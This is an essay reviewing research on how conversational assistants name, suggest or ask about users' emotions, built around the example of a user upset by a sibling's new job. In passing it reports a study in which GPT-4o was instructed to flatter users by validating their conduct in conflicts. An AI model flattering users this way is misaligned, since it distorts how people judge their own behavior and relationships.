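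It is much less clear that people feel better as a result. Hoemann and colleagues were testing for changes in granularity, and without a comparison group they couldn't have attributed a change in wellbeing to granularity anyway. To answer Dejonckheere and colleagues, an experiment would need to show that people who learn to tell their emotions apart later feel better than people who received equally engaging training in something else.

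In the study by Hoemann and colleagues, people examined their own feelings and rated them over a hundred times. A user who reads the word "resentful" in an assistant's reply gets much less practice at this. The assistant could instead present several words and let the user compare them.

### How far to narrow it down

A more specific word is also more likely to be wrong. In the tests by Okawa and colleagues, even the largest model was far better at identifying the broad group of emotions than the exact word. For the user in the car, "hurt" is a safer guess than "envious" because it covers many of the things they might feel rather than one. A user who is called envious and isn't may also feel accused.

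The evidence that specific words improve wellbeing is weak, so an assistant should have a practical reason to look for a more specific word. The best reason is that the answer would change what happens next. If the user asks whether to apply for another job at the same company, it matters whether they are disappointed at missing this one or ashamed to face the people who turned them down. Disappointment might be a reason to try again, but shame might make them avoid a job they still want. The assistant could find out which it is, without using either word, by asking, "Is it more that you wanted this job, or that you feel judged for not getting it?"

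If the user only wants to say that it was a horrible day, "horrible" is specific enough.

### "Depressed" and "traumatized"

Clinical words can specify more than a feeling. "Resentful" describes a feeling about something, while "depressed" can mean a disorder that has lasted for at least two weeks, affects sleep and appetite, and may need treatment. "Traumatized" implies both a cause for someone's distress and lasting damage. People also use "depressed" loosely to mean sad and "traumatized" to mean shaken, so a user can't be sure which meaning an assistant intends.

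The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews (2023) proposed that such words can contribute to the problems they describe. Their prevalence inflation hypothesis is about mental health awareness campaigns. They accept that these campaigns help some people recognize a disorder that would otherwise go unnoticed, but suggest that others come to interpret milder distress as a disorder, which can change how they see themselves and behave. Someone who decides that ordinary nerves are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding parties or presentations, and avoidance tends to make anxiety worse. As more people report problems, awareness campaigns seem more necessary, and further campaigns can repeat the effect.

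An assistant could have the same effect on a single user. If it told the user in the car that they sounded depressed, they might put off further applications until they felt better, and so have fewer chances to get the good news that would help.

Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis to test, and the evidence so far is indirect. Jones and McNally (2022) tried to broaden or narrow people's idea of what counts as trauma before showing them a distressing film clip. People with a broader idea were more likely to see the clip as a trauma, and those who saw it that way reported more symptoms. But the researchers didn't control who saw the clip as a trauma, so people may have seen it that way because it disturbed them more.

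Ahuvia and colleagues (2024) surveyed American college students and found that those who said they had depression felt less control over it than students with similar symptoms who didn't use the label. The label could have caused this, but it's equally possible that students adopt the label after finding that nothing they try makes a difference. The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to call their own low mood "depression" and then follow what happens. Neither study did this, and doing so would raise ethical concerns.

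There are good objections to avoiding clinical words altogether. Someone who has blamed themselves for being lazy may be relieved to learn that they have a treatable disorder, and the name gives them something to look up and a reason to see a doctor. Reported mental health problems may also have increased for reasons unrelated to labels. Altmann and colleagues (2024) found both benefits and drawbacks to adding a diagnostic label when people read about characters with mild or ambiguous problems. The label made readers more sympathetic and more supportive of treatment, but also made them think the characters had less control over their difficulties. The characters were fictional, so readers might judge themselves differently.

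A reasonable approach is to avoid introducing a clinical word for an ordinary bad day, but not to correct a user who uses one. If the user writes "I'm so depressed about this", the assistant can ask whether they mean today or have felt this way for a while. Spending an hour in a parked car after bad news is not evidence of a disorder. If the user adds that they have felt like this most days for a month, have stopped sleeping and no longer enjoy anything, the assistant should say that this could be depression and that a doctor can help find out whether it is. The clinical word is then more useful to them than knowing whether they are envious or ashamed.

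## Offering the user a word

The user in the car has written "I don't even know why I'm this upset," so they seem to want a word they can't find. Asking them to describe the feeling may not get a better answer, because they have just said they don't know. If the assistant offers a label, they have something to react to. People can often recognize a fitting word that they couldn't think of, much as they recognize a forgotten name when someone says it.

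The argument for offering a word is strongest for people with alexithymia. In surveys, about one adult in ten typically scores above the usual cut-off on questionnaires for it. Such a person might notice a tight chest and bad sleep before a family visit without connecting them to dread, and an open question requires them to make that connection, which they find hard. But they are also badly placed to notice that an offered word is wrong, so they probably have the most to lose from a bad guess.

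An accurate guess can also show users that the assistant understood them, which is what many participants in the PAIR study liked about their companion. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) found something similar. They had 28 people, nearly all graduate students, write about a stressful experience and then read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to be more constructive. One participant found it "hard to name feelings" that had run together, and the rewriting helped to separate them. Another was amazed by the model's use of "often", because it captured a gray area that a flat "I don't" would have missed. A third had never thought of a past relationship as "beneficial" until the model used the word.

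"Often" and "beneficial" aren't emotion words, though. These two participants valued a precise description of their situation, which an assistant can sometimes give without naming a feeling.

Some people also dislike accurate guesses. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions from their posts. Many were uncomfortable that it might be accurate, and some saw accuracy as a threat to their agency. These users were discussing platforms that might use the results for their own purposes, whereas someone who tells an assistant about a bad day has chosen to discuss it. But a user who wrote about a sister's new job hasn't necessarily agreed to hear that they envy her.

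### How counselors do it

Counselors have offered clients words for their feelings since at least the 1940s, when the psychologist Carl Rogers made "reflection of feeling" a central technique of what became person-centered therapy. For example, when a client describes an argument, the therapist might say, "You felt he wasn't on your side." The technique became easy to parody as repeating the client's last few words. In a 1986 essay, Rogers objected to the term "reflection of feeling", writing that he had been trying to find out whether he understood the client's inner world correctly and that each of these responses contained an unspoken question. On this view, the client judges whether the therapist has understood.

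William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing to help people change habits such as heavy drinking. It distinguishes simple reflections, which stay close to what the client said, from complex reflections, which add a meaning or feeling the client hasn't stated. For the user in the car, a simple reflection might be "You congratulated her, and then you needed some time." A complex one might be "You wanted to be glad for her, and it hurt."

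Miller and Rollnick advise understating a feeling slightly. A client who hears "you're furious" when they are annoyed tends to back away from the subject, while one who hears "a bit annoyed" may reply that it was worse than that. This advice is useful for models that exaggerate feelings, which PAIR's users complained about. Miller and Rollnick also advise phrasing a reflection as a statement. A question isn't always gentler, because it can sound like a challenge and leave the client feeling that they have to justify themselves.

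In emotion-focused therapy, which Leslie Greenberg and others developed, therapists go further beyond what the client has said. In an "empathic conjecture", the therapist guesses at a feeling the client may only be starting to notice: "I imagine there might be some shame in there too. Does that fit?" The client then compares the word with what they feel, and the therapist expects to be wrong fairly often.

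The evidence that this helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. A 2018 meta-analysis of 82 samples of therapy clients, by Robert Elliott and colleagues, found a correlation of .28 between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes. That would account for about 8% of the differences in outcome, and part of it may arise because clients who are improving think better of their therapists. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023), by Elliott and another group, found almost no relationship between therapists' use of reflections and how well clients did.

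That doesn't show that reflections are useless. Therapists may reflect more when a client is struggling, which would hide a benefit, and a count of reflections includes the clumsy ones. Trials support motivational interviewing and emotion-focused therapy, but they test whole treatments, and guessing at feelings is only one part of each. So a designer can't assume that labels help users just because counselors offer them.

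Counselors can also see a client wince, but if the user in the car reads "jealous", puts the phone down and drives home, the assistant gets no sign of how the user reacted.

### People adopt what they are told

The main argument against offering a word is that people may accept it when it's wrong. The most relevant study is *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018). The first of its two parts was a survey of 188 people about devices that track stress and emotion automatically. Respondents were very interested, and many expected such a device to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

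In the second part, 64 participants saw a display of their own skin conductance. The researchers told one group that the display showed how "alert and engaged" they were, told another that it showed how "stressed" they were, and gave the third no interpretation. All three groups saw the same kind of signal, but the interpretation significantly influenced what participants thought they were feeling. Participants described testing the system, yet they still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgment because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

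Skin conductance is a reasonable measure for this experiment because it reflects arousal but indicates very little about valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Someone's palms may sweat because they are excited, frightened or concentrating hard. The participants had a real signal of arousal, and the researchers supplied the valence. An assistant does much the same when a user says "upset" and it answers "jealous". But the study measured participants' judgments of their emotions, so it can't show how far the feelings themselves changed. A sensor may also seem more authoritative than a chatbot's guess.

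People can believe a machine's reading of their emotions even when it doesn't use a sensor. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) reports a pilot by some of the same researchers in which 12 people wrote about three emotional events while an "E-meter" supposedly judged how positive or negative their writing was. The needle actually moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. The median participant rated the meter "slightly accurate".

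Several participants tested the meter by typing cheerful or gloomy words and still found it fairly convincing. Others made excuses for its errors. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Another, whose meter read lower than their writing warranted, reasoned that the week really had been hard and that they had mostly written about minor issues. This participant seemed to think the meter had measured their true mood rather than the mood of their writing.

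Twelve people is a very small sample, and a meter with two directions will move in the right one about half the time by chance. The pilot also measured whether people believed the meter, not whether their mood moved towards it. But the results suggest that asking users "Was that accurate?" is a poor way to find out whether an assistant read them correctly.

### False heartbeats

Psychologists have studied the effects of giving people false information about their bodies since the 1960s. In a 1966 experiment by Stuart Valins, 60 male students looked at photographs of semi-nude women while listening to recordings they thought were their own heartbeat. They found a photograph more attractive if the heartbeat had sped up when they saw it. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies of feedback about the body in *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*. All five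 later experiments of this type in the review also found higher ratings with a quickening heartbeat than with a steady one. The results differed on whether a slowing heartbeat raised or lowered the ratings.

Belief may not explain the whole effect. In one of these experiments, it made no significant difference whether the men thought the sounds were heartbeats or irrelevant noise. In another, quickening sounds raised the ratings of men who knew the sounds had nothing to do with them, as long as the researchers had told them to pay attention. A quickening beat may be exciting in itself. Because the men were rating photographs, the results are also only indirect evidence about their own feelings. The same is true of *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, a tiny brain-imaging study in which people who heard false feedback about their hearts judged neutral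 faces more emotionally intense.

Experiments on anxiety are more relevant to a chatbot. In a study by Rohrmann and colleagues, 60 men gave a speech, and some of them heard comments on how physically aroused they were. Those who heard reassuring comments reported the least anxiety and those who heard alarming ones the most, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). Yet the reassured men's heart rates changed the most. This mismatch between reported anxiety and heart rate is a reason not to assume that a user who accepts a word for an emotion has also come to feel it.

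In another experiment, speech-anxious people heard false feedback about their heart rate during the second of three speeches. The feedback made no difference during that speech, but people who had heard a steady or slowing heartbeat were less anxious during the third than those who had heard a quickening one. Similarly, a label could have no visible effect when the assistant offers it but still matter the next time the user thinks about the same situation.

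The review rated only four of its 25 studies as good, so the exact sizes of these effects aren't very reliable, but their direction is fairly consistent.

### Inflated symptoms

Some of the clearest evidence that a false description can last comes from research on symptoms. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) had 78 students rate their psychological symptoms, then interviewed them about their answers and misquoted two of each student's ratings as higher than they were. Most of the students (63%) didn't notice, and a week later those students rated the two symptoms higher than they had at first.

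In *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* (2018), researchers told sixty students that they had rated one symptom higher than they really had and another lower. About 82% accepted the inflated rating and 67% the deflated one. Some made up reasons for a rating they had never given, 27% for the inflated symptom and 8% for the deflated one. When the students answered again some days later, their ratings had moved towards the inflated figure, but the effect of the deflated figure was less clear. If emotion words work the same way, an assistant that overstates a feeling does more lasting damage than one that understates it, which is another reason to follow Miller and Rollnick's advice.

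To test whether the students were only being polite to the interviewer, *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* (2020) delivered the false ratings through a bogus computer program. The program gave 80 people an "analysis" of six of their symptom ratings, four of them accurate and two inflated by two points. Forty-nine people (66%, apparently after some exclusions) accepted both errors, and most of these offered an explanation for them. When they filled in the checklist again, their ratings of the two inflated symptoms rose sharply, while their ratings of the other four rose only moderately. People who had rejected the errors also showed only a moderate rise.

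So people defer to a computer program too, and those who spot an error seem to be largely protected from its influence. But the researchers couldn't assign people to notice the error, and those who noticed may already have known their symptoms better.

The researchers in these experiments told people what they themselves had supposedly reported, so anyone who objected had to distrust either the record or their own memory. An assistant does the same thing if it guesses that a user is jealous and later says, "Last week you told me you were jealous." Saying "I wonder if you're jealous" makes no claim about what the user reported.

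### When people trust themselves

People don't always accept a device's account of their emotions. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that smartwatch users trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt. But readings that were worse than they felt sometimes worried them, and a few people whose readings were better than they felt thought the watch had dismissed their bad mood. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), users saw an analysis of the emotions in their own messages. Four reported that it didn't match what they had felt, and some people disregarded it.

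The difference may be how certain users are about what they feel. A user who writes "I'm not angry, I'm tired" will probably reject "angry". The user in the car has just said that they don't know what is wrong, so an offered label could help them more than it would help most users, but it could also mislead them more easily.

### What studies of language models add

So far, we have found no experiment in which a language model names some users' feelings but not others' and keeps the rest of the reply the same. The closest studies test something else.

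*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) had about 400 people write about gratitude. Some got text suggestions from an AI as they wrote, and others got prompts to write from. The two kinds of help made no detectable difference to how much people disclosed about their feelings, but the AI wasn't supplying names for those feelings. *Narrative-Centered Emotional Reflection* (2025) describes a prototype journaling tool. Some people who tried it said informally that they moved from broad emotion words to more nuanced descriptions, but nobody measured the change.

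Yang and colleagues did measure feelings, and participants rated their emotion 1.39 points less intense on a ten-point scale after reading the AI's version of their story. The model had changed the whole story, so the drop can't be credited to any particular word. There was also no comparison group, so the drop might have happened if participants had just waited a few minutes.

Designers therefore have to rely for now on the older studies, which used sensors, recordings and questionnaires to test false or arbitrary information. A good model is right more often than a needle that moves at random, but its accuracy may also lead users to trust it when it's wrong.

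### Does hedging protect the user?

Most designers would probably respond to this evidence by making the assistant sound less certain. Consider three ways to offer the user in the car a word:

- "You're jealous."
- "I wonder if there's some envy in this."
- "Is it envy, or have I got that wrong?"

The first is a claim about the user, who has to contradict the assistant to reject it. The second describes what the assistant is thinking. "Some" leaves room for other feelings, "in this" attaches the envy to the situation more than to the person, and the user can ignore the remark without having to disagree. The third makes it clear that "no" is an acceptable answer, but it also demands an answer. "Yes" is still the easiest one, because a user who says "no" may feel obliged to explain what the feeling is instead. (Anyone comparing these wordings in an experiment should use the same emotion word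 in all three, since "jealous" may sting more than "envy".)

Hedging probably makes a wrong word easier to reject. It is much less clear that it makes the word less influential, because all three sentences suggest envy to the user. If constructionists are right, that may be enough for the user to start interpreting the feeling as envy. Eyewitness research gives some reason for concern, because it suggests that a word can influence people even when it appears only in a question. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer asked people who had watched a film of a car accident how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. "Smashed" produced higher estimates, and a week later, people asked about cars that "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass that wasn't in the film.

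A recent experiment on AI flattery offers an analogy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no warning. Others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such validation had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

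The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But these people were still about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no warning. They also felt just as understood and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers suggest that warnings may affect how people evaluate a chatbot when they stop to think about it, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood.

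The results don't rule out a small benefit. The confidence intervals for both stronger warnings extend to a reduction of about a fifth of a standard deviation in people's belief that they were in the right, which is larger than the smallest effect the researchers had considered worth caring about. The warnings are also only loosely comparable to hedging, because a banner covers the whole conversation, while "I wonder if" applies to one guess at the moment the user reads it. And the study measured people's opinions of their own conduct, not which emotion they felt. Only the general lesson carries over, which is that people can trust a system less and still be influenced by it.

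An explanation might work better than a warning. *Inform and do no harm* found that teaching people about the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom helps to produce it, reduced false self-diagnosis after mental health awareness training. An assistant can't explain suggestion before each guess, but a developer could explain once, perhaps when a user first turns on a journaling feature, that a word can feel right because it was suggested.

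The assistant should still hedge, because it doesn't know what the user feels, but a poor guess isn't worth offering even with a hedge. The second wording seems the best default, and the third makes sense when the assistant needs an answer before it can help.

### How sure the assistant should be

A simple calculation shows how likely a word should be to fit before an assistant offers it. Let *p* be the probability that the word fits, *b* the benefit if it does, and *h* the harm if it doesn't. If we count saying nothing about the feeling as zero, offering the word is worth it on average when:

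p × b − (1 − p) × h > 0

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > h ÷ (b + h)

Suppose a wrong word does twice as much harm as a fitting word does good, so that *b* is 1 and *h* is 2. The assistant should then offer the word only if its probability of fitting is above the threshold of 2/3. At a probability of 80%, the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4. At 50%, it is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5.

Nobody has measured *b* or *h* for emotion words, so these numbers are only illustrations. But the formula depends only on the ratio between them, and designers can often make a rough judgment about that:

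| Case | Benefit (b) | Harm (h) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has asked for a word, and the word is mild | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| The user hasn't asked, and the word is mild | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The user hasn't asked, and the word could hurt | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The word sounds like an accusation | 1 | 4 | 80% |

Models would often miss these thresholds with specific words. In the tests of exact emotion words described earlier, they were right about a third of the time at best. Those scores understate how well models would do here, because they count near-synonyms as wrong, and a person who feels three things at once may recognize any of them. The largest model that Okawa and colleagues tested identified broad groups of emotions well enough to clear every threshold in the table, but only on invented scenarios, and real messages are harder to classify. A broad word also brings a smaller benefit,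 because the user learns less from "hurt" than from "envious".

Hedging lowers the threshold only if it reduces the harm of a wrong word by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of a fitting one. If "I wonder if" halves both, the threshold stays the same. Suppose a designer assumes that hedging halves only the harm, and so lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. If it actually halves both, the assistant will guess more often, and the added guesses, which have between a one-half and two-thirds chance of fitting, will make users worse off on average.

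The assistant also needs to estimate *p*, and it can't do that reliably by counting how often users agree. Suppose half of its words fit, and users accept all of those and 60% of the rest. They will accept 80% of its words overall, so the assistant will appear to clear the two-thirds threshold even though it is right only half the time. The 60% is close to the share of people who accepted false ratings in the symptom experiments. A better estimate would come from similar messages whose writers had described their feelings before seeing any guess.

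The assistant could also ask an open question instead of offering a word or saying nothing. If asking has an average value of 0.3 on the same scale, offering a word is better only if its average value is above 0.3, rather than just above zero. With *b* at 1 and *h* at 2, this raises the threshold from 67% to about 77%.

For the user in the car, envy, shame and disappointment all remain plausible, but none seems two-thirds likely. "Hurt" might be that likely, and since the user has more or less asked for help, "That sounds like it hurt" is reasonable to offer. If the user then writes, "I keep looking at her new job title and feeling sick that it's her," envy becomes much more likely, and "I wonder if there's some envy in this" might be worth saying.

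### After a wrong guess

Even an assistant that respects the two-thirds threshold could be wrong almost a third of the time, so what it does next matters. Participants in the study by Yang and colleagues reacted strongly when the model got their feelings wrong. They rated the rewritten story 1.29 points lower than their own text on a five-point scale for how well it represented their current self, and 1.93 points lower for how much it felt like their own. One said the model was "putting words in my mouth", and another asked, "Why are you trying to be me?"

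Much of this resentment came from the model writing "I" on the participants' behalf, which an assistant in a conversation doesn't normally do. The participant who complained about words in their mouth would have welcomed ideas from the AI if it had spoken as itself. This supports saying "I wonder if there's some envy in this", where "I" is clearly the assistant. It also counts against drafting a journal entry or a message to the sister that says "I've been feeling envious", unless the user has used that word.

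Participants could also edit the text, and their edits and comments show what people want to correct. One objected to a sentence saying they "commit" to embracing their identity, because they weren't that certain. Another corrected the model's misinterpretation of a five-hour meeting. A third regretted losing the "jagged parts" of her story, which the model had smoothed into a happy ending. The text often kept participants' feelings but misstated how strong or certain they were. An assistant should therefore treat "it's not that bad" as a correction, even though the user hasn't said "no".

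Suppose the assistant has suggested envy and the user replies, "No, I'm happy for her. I just really wanted it." The assistant could accept the correction and use the user's own words: "Okay, so it's about the job. You really wanted it." This is better than "It's completely normal to feel envious of a sibling," which sounds kind but repeats the rejected word and implies that the user is in denial. The assistant doesn't need a long apology, which would turn the conversation towards its own mistake, and it shouldn't immediately try "disappointed" instead.

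A user who rejects the word may be wrong. Envy is embarrassing to admit, and some people reject a word at first but accept it days later. But the assistant has no good way to tell denial from a bad guess, and the user can return to the word later. Pressing the point would also teach the user that it is easier to agree.

Getting an assistant to drop a word the user has rejected takes some deliberate design. A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation, so "envy" remains in its input after the user rejects the word and may reappear ten messages later. Developers can instruct the model not to reuse a rejected label unless the user brings it back, and test whether it complies in long conversations.

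Memory across conversations is riskier. If the assistant saves "User is jealous of sister", it records a guess as a fact, with no sign of where it came from. A later reply might begin, "Since you've been feeling jealous of your sister..." The symptom experiments suggest that many users would accept this as something they had said, and some would find reasons for it. But if the assistant saves nothing, it could make the same wrong guess next week, as happened to some PAIR users. A safer note would record the date, the event and the user's own words: "March 3: sister got the job they both applied for. User said, 'I just really wanted it.' Rejected 'envy' as a description."

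Even an accurate note can go out of date, so the assistant shouldn't assume in April that the user still feels as they did in March. Users should also be able to read and delete what the assistant has saved about their feelings. Andalibi and Buss (2020), in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, interviewed 13 American social media users about software that infers emotions. The risks they described included being misrepresented, even after their death. One compared emotional data to "therapist notes", though a therapist's notes normally distinguish what the client said from what the therapist suspected.

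## Asking for the user's own words

The user in the car doesn't know why they are this upset, but they know what their sister said and what went through their mind for an hour. They can use this to answer an open question even if they have no emotion word ready. If the assistant asks, "What was that hour in the car like?", the user might answer, "I kept thinking she never even wanted to work there." The assistant learns more from this than from a "yes" to "Is it envy?", and the user may not have noticed the thought until they wrote it down.

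A word the user chooses is also better evidence of what they feel than one they accept from the assistant, because they can't be repeating the assistant if it hasn't suggested the word. Choosing the word themselves keeps them in charge of the description. They can write "humiliated, or no, that's too strong" without having to correct the assistant.

A journaling tool called DiaryMate shows what can happen when a model supplies the words. It used a language model to write diary sentences alongside its users. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, describe users adopting the model's emotional framing in place of their own, and *Watching AI Think* (2026) warns that they may rely too much on its emotional expressions. (Both are summarizing the same earlier study.)

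Asking users for their own words doesn't avoid every risk of naming. In experiments by Nook and colleagues, participants chose their own emotion words, and reappraisal still worked less well afterwards.

### Trying a word until it fits

The philosopher Eugene Gendlin developed focusing, a method for finding words for an unclear feeling. In the 1950s, he and Carl Rogers listened to hundreds of recorded therapy sessions at the University of Chicago. According to Hendricks, in *Focusing-Oriented Experiential Psychotherapy*, the clients who did well talked in a distinctive way. They paused, groped for words and often made up a metaphor, as if comparing each phrase with something they could feel but not yet describe. Gendlin called that feeling a "felt sense", and designed focusing to teach the skill to people who didn't already have it.

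Gendlin's *An introduction to focusing* (1996) divides the method into six steps. The user in the car might go through them like this:

1. Clearing a space: They notice what is bothering them, pick out the sister's news and stand back from it a little.
2. Felt sense: They pay attention to how the whole situation feels in their body, which may be only a weight in the chest.
3. Handle: They wait for a word, phrase or image that captures this feeling. "Jealous" comes first.
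4. Resonating: They compare the word with the feeling. "Jealous" isn't quite right. "Left behind" is closer, and "like I was her practice run" fits.
5. Asking: They ask themselves what it is about the situation that feels like this.
6. Receiving: They accept whatever answer comes, without arguing with it yet.

The fourth step is the most useful for an assistant because it leaves the first word open to revision. In this example, the phrases that fit better describe what is wrong more fully than "jealous" does, even though they aren't emotion words.

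Focusing also allows a person to have nothing to say at first. In *Experiential Focusing and Psychotherapy* (2012), Gendlin notes that a person may begin with a blank or a vague tension, which he expects to change in under a minute. A user can leave a chat open for as long as they like, without the awkwardness that a minute's silence can cause with a therapist.

Hendricks describes a client who felt "yucky-tense" all over and didn't know why. The therapist asked what was in the tenseness. The client first called it constricted and rigid, then realized it was about a situation with her sister, and eventually found that she was tired of condemning her sister and wanted to be kind. The therapist could hardly have guessed this from "yucky-tense".

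Therapists who use focusing often repeat the client's new words so that the client can check whether they fit. An assistant can do the same by quoting the user. If the user writes "it's sort of heavy", the assistant might reply, "Heavy. Does that cover it, or is there more to it?" Replying "So you're feeling sad" would replace the user's word while they were still testing it.

The evidence for focusing is mostly about therapy as a whole. *Restoring the wholeness of being* cites more than 50 studies linking focusing to good outcomes, but people who can describe their experience in this way may have done well anyway. Relief when a word fits doesn't prove that the word was accurate, because the word may have helped shape the feeling.

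Even therapists committed to using the client's words sometimes suggest their own. In another of Hendricks's examples, a widow says that she wants someone to take care of. The therapist asks whether it feels right to say that she wants "to connect in a way that makes a difference". The widow cries and says that this is exactly it.

*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews 45 studies of AI tools for reflecting on emotions. One tool uses a language model to turn people's bodily felt senses into haiku. This may help someone who is stuck, but here too the model supplies much of the wording. An assistant can stay closer to the user's words by asking about a word they have just used.

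### Questions steer too

A question presupposes whatever has to be true for it to have a straightforward answer. "How angry were you?" presupposes that the user was angry. A user who answers "very" or "a little" accepts that premise, and one who wasn't angry has to reject it. "How did that make you feel?" doesn't name an emotion, but it presupposes that the user felt one and that the event caused it.

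Small differences in wording can change what people report about themselves. In a 1975 paper, Elizabeth Loftus described asking people whether they got headaches "frequently" and, if so, how often. They reported an average of 2.2 a week. Others, asked the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently", reported an average of 0.7.

The table ranks some questions for the user in the car, from those that assume the most to those that assume the least.

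| Question | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| "How jealous were you?" | The user was jealous, and only the degree is in doubt. |
| "Why did her news hurt so much?" | The news hurt, and it hurt a lot. |
| "How did her news make you feel?" | The user had a feeling, and the news caused it. |
| "What were you feeling while you sat there?" | The user had a feeling at the time. |
| "What was that hour in the car like?" | The user can say something about the hour. |

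"Were you jealous?" doesn't presuppose jealousy, because "no" is a direct answer. But it still offers the user a label, so it has the same risks as other offered labels.

The question that assumes least may draw out too little. If the assistant asks "What was that hour like?", the user might just say "long". The assistant can then ask something narrower, as long as it builds on what the user has said. The user has already called themselves upset, so "When did you start to feel upset?" assumes nothing they haven't said.

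Questions also steer people by choosing the topic. In *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to move or have a child, discussed it with one of two chatbots. Both used the same language model, with instructions to keep its questions neutral and non-leading. One generated a question at each turn. The other also tracked which kinds of consideration a person had neglected and sometimes asked prepared questions about them, such as "What emotions come up when you think about making this decision?"

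People who talked to the simpler chatbot used more words associated with reasoning (by about half a standard deviation), while the other group used more words for emotions (by about a third of a standard deviation). This isn't surprising, since people who are asked about emotions will mention them. Word counts also don't show what anyone felt. But the results mean that telling a chatbot to be neutral doesn't stop it from influencing how people describe their situation. An assistant that keeps asking the user in the car for reasons may get a well-argued account of the hiring decision without learning that the user cried.

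### How much to ask for

Once the user has found a word, the assistant could ask for another. Vera Vine and another group of psychologists tested whether a fuller description helps. *Less is more?* (2019) reports their experiment, which Ariely and colleagues cite on brief labeling. They asked 82 people to imagine themselves in an emotional story, label their emotions either exhaustively or minimally, and then list ways they might cope.

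People who had labeled their emotions minimally felt clearer about them and planned more problem solving. They also planned slightly more reappraisal, but this difference was only marginally significant. The groups didn't differ in how often they planned to seek support or do something active to improve their mood, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

The result doesn't show that brief labeling is better than none, because every participant labeled something. The participants were also responding to an imaginary situation. Still, the result is a reason not to follow each answer with "And what else are you feeling?" A complete list may be useful to a researcher, but if the user in the car says "humiliated, mostly", the assistant has enough to respond.

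Participants also tended to choose the fifth or sixth plan on their list as the one they would most likely use. An assistant that asks what might help may do well to let the user give a few ideas before developing the first.

### A list, a page or a chatbot

A recent field study let people decide for themselves how much to write. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, gave 33 adults an app for recording their emotions for about a week. Each time, they could choose a quick form, four open prompts or a conversation with a chatbot. The prompts were:

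- "How would you describe what you're feeling right now?"
- "Did your body give you any clues about this feeling?"
- "What do you think sparked this emotion?"
- "Can you pin down the moment or thought that started it?"

Of the 505 entries, 433 used the quick form, 52 the open prompts and 20 the chatbot. A technical fault lost the chatbot data of four participants, so the true number of chatbot entries was probably higher. Participants said they used the quick form when they were busy or their feelings weren't very intense. One used the open prompts when she couldn't tell which category her feeling belonged in.

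The longer entries mainly added context. They didn't differ significantly in how pleasant or activated people said they felt, or in how many emotions they reported. One participant who had selected only "Depressed" described a fight with her spouse, a puffy face and a sense that he wasn't willing to understand her in her answers to the prompts. "Sleepy" meant exhaustion after an overnight train journey in one entry and a lack of motivation at work in another. Someone who had chosen "Hopeful" then wrote "excited stressed", a phrase that a list is unlikely to contain.

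The chatbot sometimes helped people work out what was wrong. One participant first mentioned tiredness and low motivation, then described having to "babysit" colleagues on two projects and listen to friends' troubles with nobody to tell about their own. By the end, they knew they wanted to go out for dinner. An assistant that had answered the first message with "It sounds like you're burned out" might have ended the conversation before then.

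However, in all three methods, participants first chose one of four combinations of pleasantness and activation, then selected words from a list. What they wrote afterwards elaborated on words the app had supplied, so the study didn't test open questions alone and can't show which words they would have found on their own. Participants also chose which method to use, and may have written more when they had more to say.

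### When asking becomes a burden

Several participants complained that the chatbot took too long, and some found it repetitive because it restated what they had said. Answering a question can take the user five minutes, and it takes the most effort when they are exhausted or very distressed. *Scoping the Landscape* criticizes many current tools for demanding the most from users at these times. It suggests that chatbots keep their messages short at first and move to open-ended conversation as the person recovers. This proposal still needs testing, but it would suit the user in the car, who may be writing from the driver's seat.

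Developers often try to prevent such problems with instructions. The chatbot in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) had instructions to acknowledge the user's situation, ask for clarification when an answer was vague, avoid repeating itself, and leave any new interpretation to the user. These rules are sensible, but a model may not follow them.

Nepal and colleagues checked this in the transcripts of a randomized trial. The trial compared a GPT-4o chatbot that helped young adults think about their careers with a written survey with nearly the same questions. In the first of its two studies, the chatbot was told to ask one question at a time, but it asked for several answers in 39% of its messages. In the second, larger study, people in both groups wrote roughly 1,400 words each. Those who had talked to the chatbot ended up slightly less committed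 to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

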